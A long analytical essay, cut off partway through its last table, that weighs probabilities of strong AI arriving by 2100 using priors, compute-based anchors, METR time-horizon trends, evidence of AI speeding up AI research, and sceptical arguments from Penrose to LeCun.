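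Total US research effort grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. Davidson estimates from the number of published papers that AI research has been growing by about 11% a year, so each year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many attempts as a year in a typical field. This raises his estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036, given no AGI by the end of 2020, from 4% to 8%.

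Counting research effort instead of calendar years makes much less difference to the forecast for 2100, because fast growth increases the count of past failures as well as future attempts. With $b=299$ and 70 calendar years of failure counted as 174 ordinary ones, the formula gives about a 28% chance of AGI by 2100 if AI research keeps growing at 11% a year all century, but no field can grow that fast for long without running out of people. If growth slows to 4% after 2036, as Davidson assumes, the chance is about 18%, almost the same as when counting calendar years.

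Measuring attempts by growth in computation gives the highest probabilities. The price of computation fell by a factor of about 100 billion between 1956 and 2020, and companies have also been spending far more on it. If each 1% increase in the largest amount used to train a system counts as an attempt, Davidson's central estimate for 2036 rises to 15%. Part of this rise comes from starting the count only when enough computation to run something like a human brain became affordable, which leaves out most of the failed attempts. The 15% figure also depends on estimates of how much computation AGI would need, so it no longer entirely ignores the technology.

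Davidson gives roughly equal weight to years, researchers and computation, and allows a 10% chance that AGI is impossible. He estimates the probability of AGI at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with low and high estimates for 2100 of 5% and 35%.

He calculated these figures in 2021, and the near-term one is now out of date. He worked out that if 2025 ended without AGI, the 8% would drop to 4.6%, because almost a third of the period would have passed. By the same reasoning, the 20% drops only to about 17%. Both figures leave out everything AI systems have learned to do since 1956, which many people would consider the most important evidence.

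### Most centuries can't be the most important one

Karnofsky thinks there is a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century of all, because AI could settle what happens for billions of years. He says the number of centuries is close to the biggest reason he used to hesitate over this view. Humans have existed for 50,000 to about 5 million years, or 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, a century picked at random has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

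He replies that we haven't picked a century at random. If billions of years lie ahead, we live very near the beginning, where we would expect to find the events that decide how the rest goes. He thinks it reasonable to expect people or their descendants to launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 1,000 centuries. That gives each of those centuries about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the decisive one. He admits that this is still about 100 times lower than he needs. To close the gap, he points to other ways the present is unusual. For example, the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history.

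Someone who finds talk of galaxies absurd can reject this reply, but doing so also weakens the objection, because the 1 in 10 million figure depends on the same long future.

Karnofsky also replies that we should distrust any reasoning that would lead people who really did live in the most important century to conclude that they didn't. A sceptic can answer that assuming one's lottery ticket has lost is a good rule, even though the winner will be wrong until she checks the numbers.

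A lottery player who sees her number printed in a newspaper can reasonably believe she has won, even at odds of millions to one, because newspapers rarely make a mistake that happens to match her ticket. Claims to live at a turning point in history are much less reliable, since people have often made them and most have been wrong. Karnofsky admits in *AI Timelines* that he has sometimes felt his own claim looked like self-delusion. The fact that clever people believe such a claim is therefore weak evidence for it, and the case has to rest on particular facts about AI.

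The objection is also weaker against strong AI than against Karnofsky's larger claim. He gives transformative AI about a two-thirds chance this century. If it arrives, he gives at least a 50% chance that humans soon stop being the main force in world events, and if that happens, at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying the three gives about 17%. Someone can reject either of the later steps and still expect strong AI by 2100. A doubter who uses the number of centuries as an argument against strong AI itself must also claim that strong AI would almost certainly make its century the most important one.

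### Steady growth and long-run acceleration

The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for about two centuries. At 3% a year it doubles in 23 years. Karnofsky thinks AI that can automate research could push growth to 100% a year or more, doubling the economy at least once a year. Nothing like that has happened before, and if it were close, one might expect growth in rich countries to be speeding up already. He considers this a reasonable argument, and it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts of transformative AI before 2036.

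He answers that two centuries is a short stretch of economic history. Growth has mostly accelerated over thousands of years, and *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study he cites, finds that growth would become explosive between 2043 and 2065 if the pattern continued. On this view, the steady growth since the industrial revolution is a pause in that acceleration.

There are good reasons not to rely on those dates. Karnofsky notes that economists disagree about whether the old data show a continuous acceleration or several separate periods, each faster than the last. The model also fits the industrial revolution poorly. And growth depends partly on the number of people, but as people became richer they had fewer children. The acceleration may not resume unless machines can replace the missing workers, and whether they can is the question in dispute. The long-run trend therefore can't show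 that strong AI is coming, though it does show that two centuries of steady growth are a poor reason to rule it out.

### How much evidence a prior demands

A prior tells a forecaster how strong the rest of the evidence has to be. The calculation is easiest in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if strong AI arrives by 2100})}{P(\text{evidence if it does not})}.$$

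Davidson's central estimate of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and the Forecasting Research Institute panel's 80% is odds of 4 to 1. To get from one to the other, a forecaster needs evidence that is 16 times as likely if strong AI arrives this century as if it doesn't. Starting from Davidson's low estimate of 5%, she needs a factor of 76, and from his high estimate of 35%, about 7. Getting from 20% to Karnofsky's two thirds takes a factor of 8, which fits his view that the burden of proof isn't enormous.

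Four pieces of evidence that each favour strong AI by two to one would give the factor of 16, but only if they are independent. Two surveys of people who have read the same papers don't count as two full pieces. A forecaster who starts from Davidson's 20% can't count the growth in researchers and computation again, because that figure already includes it, but she can count what the systems built with that computation can do and how fast they are improving.

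## What do computing power and measured progress add?

Forecasters have tried to improve on a prior such as Davidson's 20% in two ways. Some estimate how much computation strong AI would need and when a company could afford it. Others measure what existing systems can do and project the trend. Both approaches suggest a probability above 20%, but how far above depends on whether computation can keep growing after about 2030 and whether systems that do well in tests also do well in ordinary work.

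### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy tried to date transformative AI by working out when someone could afford to train it. Training is the stage in which a system learns from data, and it takes an enormous amount of computation. Nobody knew how much a transformative system would need, so Cotra took estimates from biology, which she called "biological anchors". Her method has four steps:

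1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does. Her colleague Joseph Carlsmith had put it at very roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second. Cotra assumed that a transformative system would need about ten times as much, because it would probably be less efficient than a brain.
2. Infer the computation needed for training. A brain that runs at $10^{15}$ operations a second for a billion seconds (about 32 years) does $10^{24}$ operations, which gives a low estimate. A very high one, $10^{41}$, covers everything our ancestors' nervous systems computed over the course of evolution. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, based on how much data artificial neural networks of different sizes need.
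3. Project how much computation the biggest spender can buy. Cotra assumed that the price would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years. She also assumed that the largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it hit 1% of US output.
4. Find the year in which the affordable amount reaches each estimate, and weight the results by how plausible each estimate is.

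Suppose training takes $10^{33}$ operations with 2020 algorithms. A dollar bought about $10^{17}$ operations in 2020, so on Cotra's assumptions $1 billion would buy about $4 \times 10^{26}$ in 2025, and better algorithms would make these equivalent to about $1.6 \times 10^{27}$ operations with 2020 algorithms. The affordable amount then doubles roughly every nine months and reaches $10^{33}$ around 2040. If training takes 1,000 times as much, the date moves only to about 2051. So if growth continues, even a huge error in the requirement shifts the date by only about a decade.

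Karnofsky summarises the method's results as a chance of transformative AI of over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. These estimates aren't fully independent of Davidson's prior, since both use the falling price of computation.

The best-known criticism came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and AI systems turn computation into ability in such different ways that we can learn almost nothing about how much computation AI needs from how much the brain uses. A new method could cut the requirement by a factor nobody can predict. He also pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison in 1988 to forecast human-level machines around 2010.

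Karnofsky replied that the anchors are most useful as a loose upper limit on the date. If someone finds a much better method than today's, transformative AI will come sooner than the anchors suggest, which makes arrival this century more likely. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky, who thought the dates were too late, but not to someone who thinks that present methods would fail with any amount of computation.

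In 2022, Cotra shortened her timeline, giving transformative AI a 35% chance by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2040. She did so partly because she had come to think AI could transform the world by automating AI research, without first automating most other work.

The 2020 report is now mainly of historical interest, but some of its assumptions have been tested. OpenAI used about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train GPT-3 in 2020. Epoch AI estimates about $2 \times 10^{25}$ for GPT-4 in 2023 and $5 \times 10^{26}$ for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. Training computation therefore grew about 4.4 times a year, and the 2025 figure is close to the $4 \times 10^{26}$ that Cotra's assumptions imply. Algorithms improved much faster than she expected. Epoch AI estimates that the computation language models need for a given performance halves about every eight months. GPT-4 used about 20 times as much computation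 as a brain does in 32 years and didn't transform the world, so the low estimate, to which Cotra had given little weight, was too low.

### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has each system attempt the same tasks. They range from one-step jobs that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds to research problems that can occupy an expert for eight hours, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. Systems usually do worse on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve of this form:

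$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}.$$

Here $t$ is the time a skilled person needs for a task, and $k$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The system's time horizon, $h$, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A system with a 12-hour horizon therefore succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. The system itself may not work for 12 hours, and it can still fail at shorter tasks.

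*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

Estimates of the growth rate have risen too. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time for models since 2023 at 131 days. Part of the drop came from changes to the test rather than the models, because METR's older set of tasks gave 165 days for the same period. Faisal reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months in the November update, or about tenfold growth a year.

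If the horizon is now 40 hours, it has to double between five and six times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. That would take until the middle of 2028 if it doubles every 3.6 months, and until early 2030 if it doubles every seven months. The difference hardly matters for a forecast about 2100, which depends more on whether the trend continues and whether the tests measure the right thing.

The measurements are least reliable for the best systems. METR can't find a system's limit without tasks that the system fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks in the set. Lee reports that the confidence interval for the model's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added more open-ended tasks and some that it estimates would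 take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin complains that METR timed too few people and recruited them from its own peers, which biased the sample. If METR's testers are slower than real experts, its time horizons are too long. But with a doubling time of 3.6 months, even a tenfold error in the horizons would move a forecast by only about a year, while an error in the growth rate would matter much more.

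### A combined index, and a test that wore out

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI fits a statistical model that gives each benchmark a difficulty and each AI system an ability. It can then compare systems that have taken different tests, much as chess ratings can be used to compare players who have never met. GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150.

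Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, measured at 80% success. The agreement between the two measures is reassuring, but both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark.

Epoch AI needs many benchmarks partly because each one soon becomes too easy. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning the best systems score too high for the test to show which is better. MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in March 2021, took a little longer. The best system at the time solved 6.9% of them. That summer, forecasters commissioned by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt expected a score of about 13% by June 2022, but Google's Minerva reached 50% that month. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored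 about 95% on a sample of 500 problems.

The forecasters badly underestimated progress on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. But solving such problems is only a small part of a mathematician's work, and some people had wrongly thought a high score would require general intelligence.

### From tests to work

The usual time horizon is the task length at which a system succeeds only half the time, and few employers would accept that rate. METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 1 hour 10 minutes, about a tenth of its 50% horizon. If the fitted curve holds at higher success rates, the system's 95% horizon was about five minutes. Such failures matter a great deal in surgery, or in any long project where an early mistake spoils everything after it, but less where someone can easily check the result and run the system again.

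Real tasks are also messier than test tasks. Witkin lists differences that METR itself acknowledges: in the tests, a computer marks the answers, the system doesn't have to deal with people or other AI systems, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes rarely do lasting damage. Lee adds that people at work often have to work out what needs doing, and may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

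Newsroom America describes two new METR tests that depend on judgement. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In the other, the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Mother Jones reports that in the same month, an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A computer can check a formal proof, and developers can train a system on millions of such checks. They can't train a system this way to choose good research questions, because it may take years to find out whether a question was good.

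In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on office work that Epoch AI actually needed done. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The best evidence about real work comes from inside AI companies. Naam calculates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted OpenAI's figure for unclear instructions and broken tools. Task lengths projected from the Epoch index are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's, and he finds that the gap between the projections and the company figures is growing.

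OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) became more successful at long tasks between March and October 2026. Their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

These figures are compatible with Naam's. If we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of the two ranges and draw METR's kind of curve through them, the 50% horizon rises from about 51 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months. But the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two points don't determine a curve very well, and researchers may have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved. Still, on this calculation, AI systems seem to be getting better at completing long tasks much faster than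 they are becoming reliable at short ones.

None of these tests covers physical work. That doesn't matter for strong AI, but a trend in software tasks can't show when robots will be good enough for HLMI or full automation of labour.

### Why growth in computation may slow

Training computation can't grow more than fourfold a year for long. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) examined power, chips and other limits, and estimated that a training run of about $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations would be feasible by 2030. That run would use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's training and need several gigawatts of electricity, the output of several large power stations. To go further, developers would need new power plants, transmission lines and chip factories, which take years to build.

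Money may run out even if power and chips don't. If the computation used in training grows by 4.4 times a year and a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much each year, spending has to roughly triple every year. The cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion now to $243 billion in five years and $59 trillion in ten, about half of the world's yearly output. Growth in spending has to slow sometime in the 2030s, unless AI has made the economy vastly larger by then.

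For now, customers are helping to pay for the growth. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. But revenue can't keep growing this fast for long either, since it comes out of the same world economy.

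Part of the recent progress may also have come from a change that can't be repeated. Developers have been putting a rising share of their computation into reinforcement learning, in which a system practises tasks and learns from its successes. *METR Time Horizons* argued early in 2026 that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computation. METR's November figures don't yet show a slowdown.

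### AI that speeds up AI research

A slowdown in computation would matter less if AI systems could find better ways to use it. The strongest evidence that they are already helping comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause this. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it has lasted.

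In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though it considers this figure very uncertain. If the figure is right, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's extra help. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions, which the report discloses.

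The acceleration can be interpreted in other ways. METR warns that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, and that the index may exaggerate progress because it measures tasks that are easy to check, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Naam says that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public models came from catching up with competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

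OpenAI's results are harder to reconcile with a general doubling. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's, and published richer data than Anthropic did. The increase was small even though the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October. Despite the small increase, OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model with "High" ability to improve AI, according to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

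Employees report much bigger gains than the test scores show. Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR regards this as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly in informal polls and speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company equally. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes only twice as fast. Anthropic also reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

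Faster research doesn't necessarily lead to runaway improvement. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating, even without more computation. METR's report made him much more confident of the first claim but only moderately more confident of the second. For progress to keep accelerating, better AI has to do more research, the extra research has to produce useful results even when chips for experiments are scarce, and those results have to lead to still better AI.

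The strength of this loop determines whether progress fades out or keeps growing. If each improvement leads to another half its size, the total is $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \dots = 2$. If each leads to another 1.2 times its size, the total grows without limit. Davidson thinks that a doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computation makes extra research labour almost useless, but that the shortage could still hold progress back later.

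Forecasters in an earlier pilot survey thought a dramatic acceleration unlikely. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in pace for two years before 2029. The experts gave a median chance of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. Assuming AI could beat people at month-long open-ended research projects, the superforecasters put the chance at 18%, while the experts' figure barely changed. With so few people, these numbers are only suggestive.

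Cotra, who now works at METR, has become more alarmed. Mother Jones quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". The inference is naive because it assumes the loop stays strong and progress on checkable tasks spreads to the rest of research. OpenAI's data give some reason to doubt both assumptions.

### What happens if the fast years end without strong AI

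While training computation grows fourfold a year, each year's systems use far more of it than any before them. If strong AI needs only more computation and steady improvements in method, it will probably arrive during this period. Once growth slows, each year adds less, and if strong AI still hasn't arrived, that is evidence that it needs something else. The chance of it arriving in a given year could therefore peak around 2030 and then fall.

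Suppose a forecaster gives strong AI a 40% chance by the end of 2041. From 2027 onwards, this is the same as a constant chance of about 3.3% a year. Let $p$ be the yearly chance over the remaining 59 years. The chance by the end of the century is then

$$1 - 0.6 \times (1-p)^{59}.$$

| Yearly chance after 2041 | Chance by the end of 2100 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| Davidson's calendar-year prior, 0.26% in 2042 and falling | 48% |
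| 1% | 67% |
| 2% | 82% |
| 3.3%, with no fall | 92% |

A 1% chance each year brings her to Karnofsky's two thirds, and a 2% chance brings her slightly above the Forecasting Research Institute panel's 80%. So she can expect today's boom to fail, think strong AI becomes much less likely in any given year afterwards, and still consider it more likely than not this century.

She would finish below 50% only if she put the yearly chance after 2041 at about 0.3% or less, which seems low. Even if the price of computation halved only every five years, a fixed budget would buy about 3,600 times as much in 2100 as in 2041, and researchers would have 59 years to find better methods. But chips might reach physical limits before then, and a long failure could drive away funding, as has happened in AI before.

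She can reach a low figure more easily by disputing the 40%. If she gives strong AI a 10% chance by 2041 and 0.3% a year after that, the total for 2100 is about 25%. To defend the 10%, she would need a reason to think that present methods will stop improving well short of strong AI, even though the tasks they can handle have grown from a few minutes to about a week in less than four years.

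## What are the strongest reasons for a low probability?

A forecaster who gives strong AI less than a 10% chance before 2100 has to think it very unlikely for a very long time. If the yearly chance is $p$ throughout the 74 years from 2027 to 2100, the chance that strong AI arrives is $1-(1-p)^{74}$. Keeping this below 10% requires

$$p < 1 - 0.9^{1/74} \approx 0.0014,$$

which is about 0.14% a year, or 1 in 700. For a 5% total the limit is about 1 in 1,440, and for 1% it is about 1 in 7,400. The chance doesn't have to be the same every year. She could put 8% on the present boom and spread the other 2% over the rest of the century.

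Davidson's calendar-year calculation, which ignores everything AI systems can do, gave a chance of 1 in 370 for 2027. That is nearly twice the yearly limit for a total of 10% before 2100. So a sceptic who dismisses the recent progress still needs a reason to think that strong AI is harder than Davidson's comparisons suggest, or that something will stop people from building it.

A reason for a low probability has to be quite convincing. Suppose someone would give strong AI an 80% chance if a particular obstacle didn't exist, and no chance if it did. For her overall probability to be 10%, she has to be 87.5% sure that the obstacle exists, since 12.5% of 80% is 10%. If she is only 50% sure, her overall probability is 40%.

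### Proofs that machines can't do it

The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that no computer can reproduce a mathematician's understanding. His argument starts from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which applies to any consistent set of axioms and mechanical rules, $F$, that is strong enough for arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a statement $G$ that amounts to "$F$ cannot prove this statement". Because $F$ is consistent, it can't prove $G$, so $G$ is true. Penrose says that a mathematician can see that $G$ is true, so she can do something that $F$ can't. Since $F$ could be any program, he concludes that no program can do everything she does.

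The weak step is the claim that she can see that $G$ is true, because she can see this only if she knows that $F$ is consistent. Mathematicians are confident that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but a program that could imitate a mathematician would be so complicated that nobody could tell by looking at it whether its rules ever lead to a contradiction. She can prove only that if $F$ is consistent, then $G$ is true, and $F$ can prove that too.

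*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), which applies incompleteness to language models, accepts that human reasoning has the same limit if it can be modelled as a finite formal system. Penrose thinks it can't, so his argument requires the brain to use physics that no computer can simulate. He proposes that it does so through quantum processes inside brain cells, a theory that few neuroscientists accept. Even if he is right, people might one day build an intelligent device that uses the same physics, as he acknowledges.

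Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that no computer can match human intelligence. They say that human intelligence comes from the brain and body, a complex system whose behaviour depends on its history and keeps changing with its surroundings. In their view, mathematics can't model such a system accurately enough to reproduce what it does, and a computer can only run mathematical models.

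This is a good argument against simulating a particular person's brain, but a machine can match someone's performance without simulating her. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 without any model of his brain. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that chess has fixed rules and most human work doesn't. Their own example of an open-ended task was conversation, and in 2019 they argued on mathematical grounds that machines could never fully master it. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a language model at the same time. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time. The test was too short to show that the model had fully mastered conversation, but it does show that a machine can often pass for a person in a brief chat without a model of the human brain.

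### The intractability theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make a more technical argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what a person did in each. She has to find a program, no longer than a fixed length, that picks a suitable behaviour more often than random guessing would. Their theorem is that this task is intractable, meaning that the time it takes quickly becomes impractical as the situations become more complicated. The IT news site Computable reports that the lead author, Iris van Rooij, calls AGI with human-level cognition "impossible", and that there will never be enough computing power to reach it through machine learning.

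In their proof, van Rooij and colleagues argue that anyone who could solve Dr Ingenia's task could also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which computer scientists already consider intractable. In that problem, a set of data either follows a short, efficient rule perfectly or looks random to every short program, and the solver has to tell which.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the two tasks involve different data. In Perfect-vs-Chance, the data can come from any efficient process, including a cryptographic function designed to be impossible to reverse. Human behaviour is much more orderly; chess players' moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. A method could therefore learn human behaviour and still fail on cryptographic data. The proof works only if Dr Ingenia's method has to work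 on every kind of data, in which case the theorem shows that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out things that machines already do. Every step still works if one replaces "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in the ImageNet collection", but neural networks have labelled those photographs well since 2012. The proof would even rule out a machine learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

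Neerlandistiek (2024), a website for Dutch language and literature, describes the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". In practice, developers do make such assumptions, for instance by designing image networks to suit the structure of natural images. Guerzhoy thinks any repaired proof would have to show that no such assumptions could work for human behaviour.

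One way to repair the proof would be to find a part of human behaviour that is as hard to learn as scrambled data. Carrying out complicated algorithms might seem to qualify, but Guerzhoy points out that people usually need pen and paper to do this, and a machine that can learn from the written steps has an easier task. He argues only that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable, and doesn't claim to have proved that it is learnable.

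Finding mathematical proofs is provably hard in general, but *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (2024) notes that such results concern the worst cases. Human mathematicians can't solve those either, and the problems people care about may be much easier.

Dr Ingenia's task also differs from building strong AI because her program has to behave as people do, while strong AI only has to do the work as well as they do. A system that learns to write software by running its programs and seeing which ones fail doesn't need to predict what a human programmer would have typed.

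### What the Chinese room leaves open

Searle's Chinese room argument concerns whether a machine has a mind, not how well it performs, although people often cite it as proof that strong AI is impossible. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, copies out the answers the rulebook gives, and passes them back. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. Searle concludes that running the right program isn't enough for understanding.

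Searle's Chinese room argument assumes from the start that the room gives excellent answers. If those answers included excellent tax advice, the room would be doing an accountant's work, whether or not anything in it understood tax. Fisher and Severini read Searle and the philosopher Colin McGinn as holding that intelligence is inherently biological, which would make "artificial intelligence" a contradiction. That would change what we should call the machine, but it could still replace the accountant.

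### If present methods aren't enough

Many critics think strong AI is possible but that today's language models won't lead to it. The best known is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. Alliancy, a French business magazine, reported in September 2026 that he still considers these models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

One of LeCun's reasons is that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that she has taken in roughly $10^{14}$ bytes through her eyes. That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. He left Meta to start a company that builds "world models", systems that learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings.

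He has also argued that errors build up. A language model writes one piece of a word at a time. If each piece has a chance $e$ of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, then an answer of $n$ pieces is right with probability $(1-e)^n$. With $e = 0.1\%$ and $n = 10{,}000$, this probability is about 1 in 22,000. But AI systems now complete software tasks that require writing far more than 10,000 pieces. They can test their work and fix mistakes, so the assumption that they never recover is wrong.

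Marcus has argued for years that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data and badly on unfamiliar ones, and that they need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. He and LeCun disagree about what is missing, but both propose ways to build more capable machines. LeCun has said that machines will certainly surpass people in every field where people are intelligent, and that the only questions are when and how.

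Many researchers share their doubts about scaling. For a 2025 report on the future of AI research, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. It isn't clear how much a method can change before it stops being a "current approach". Developers have since made much heavier use of reinforcement learning, and some respondents might count that as something new. The question also has no deadline, so a researcher can think scaling will fail and still give strong AI an 80% chance before 2100 if she expects someone to find better methods.

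How much this should lower a forecast for 2100 depends on how many ideas are missing and how long they take to find. Suppose strong AI needs three more breakthroughs, one after another, and each takes 20 years on average, with the same chance of success every year. If breakthroughs arrive at random at this rate, the expected number over the next 74 years is $74/20 = 3.7$, and the chance of getting at least three is

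$$1 - e^{-3.7}\left(1 + 3.7 + \frac{3.7^2}{2}\right) \approx 71\%.$$

The chance of getting all three breakthroughs within ten years is only 1.4%. So this forecaster can think the AI companies are quite wrong about the next decade and still consider strong AI likely this century. For her probability of strong AI by 2100 to fall below 10%, she would have to think each breakthrough takes about 67 years on average.

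She might have some reason to expect a long wait. Fisher and Severini cite "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", an economics paper whose results suggest that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If AI followed this pattern and research effort stayed constant, all the work between now and 2100 would produce only as much progress as 18 years at today's pace. That is still longer than the 14 years since neural networks first became good at ImageNet. Research effort has also been growing quickly, and AI systems may add to it.

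Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of exponential forecasts, argues that technologies follow an S-curve, growing fast and then leveling off at a ceiling. This is often true, but the ceiling is hard to predict. According to Fisher and Severini, Modis fitted such a curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at about 72%. US internet use is now about 92%. Even if AI progress follows an S-curve, it could level off above human performance.

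The economist Daron Acemoglu gives a reason it might level off sooner. Where there is no good information about the right outcome, as in much of management, AI systems have to learn from what people do, so he doesn't expect them to do better than people. This is a stronger argument against superintelligence than against strong AI, which only needs to match people. But AI systems that copy people's decisions may still do worse than people if the data leave out the reasons for those decisions.

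### Ten things that all have to go right

The best-known very low estimate comes from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 Is Less Than 1% Likely*. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labour, which they put at $25 an hour. They list ten conditions that must hold by 2043 and estimate the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones hold.

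| Condition | Chance, given those above | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| The cost of running it falls below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
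| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| Trouble caused by AI doesn't delay it | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| A pandemic doesn't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

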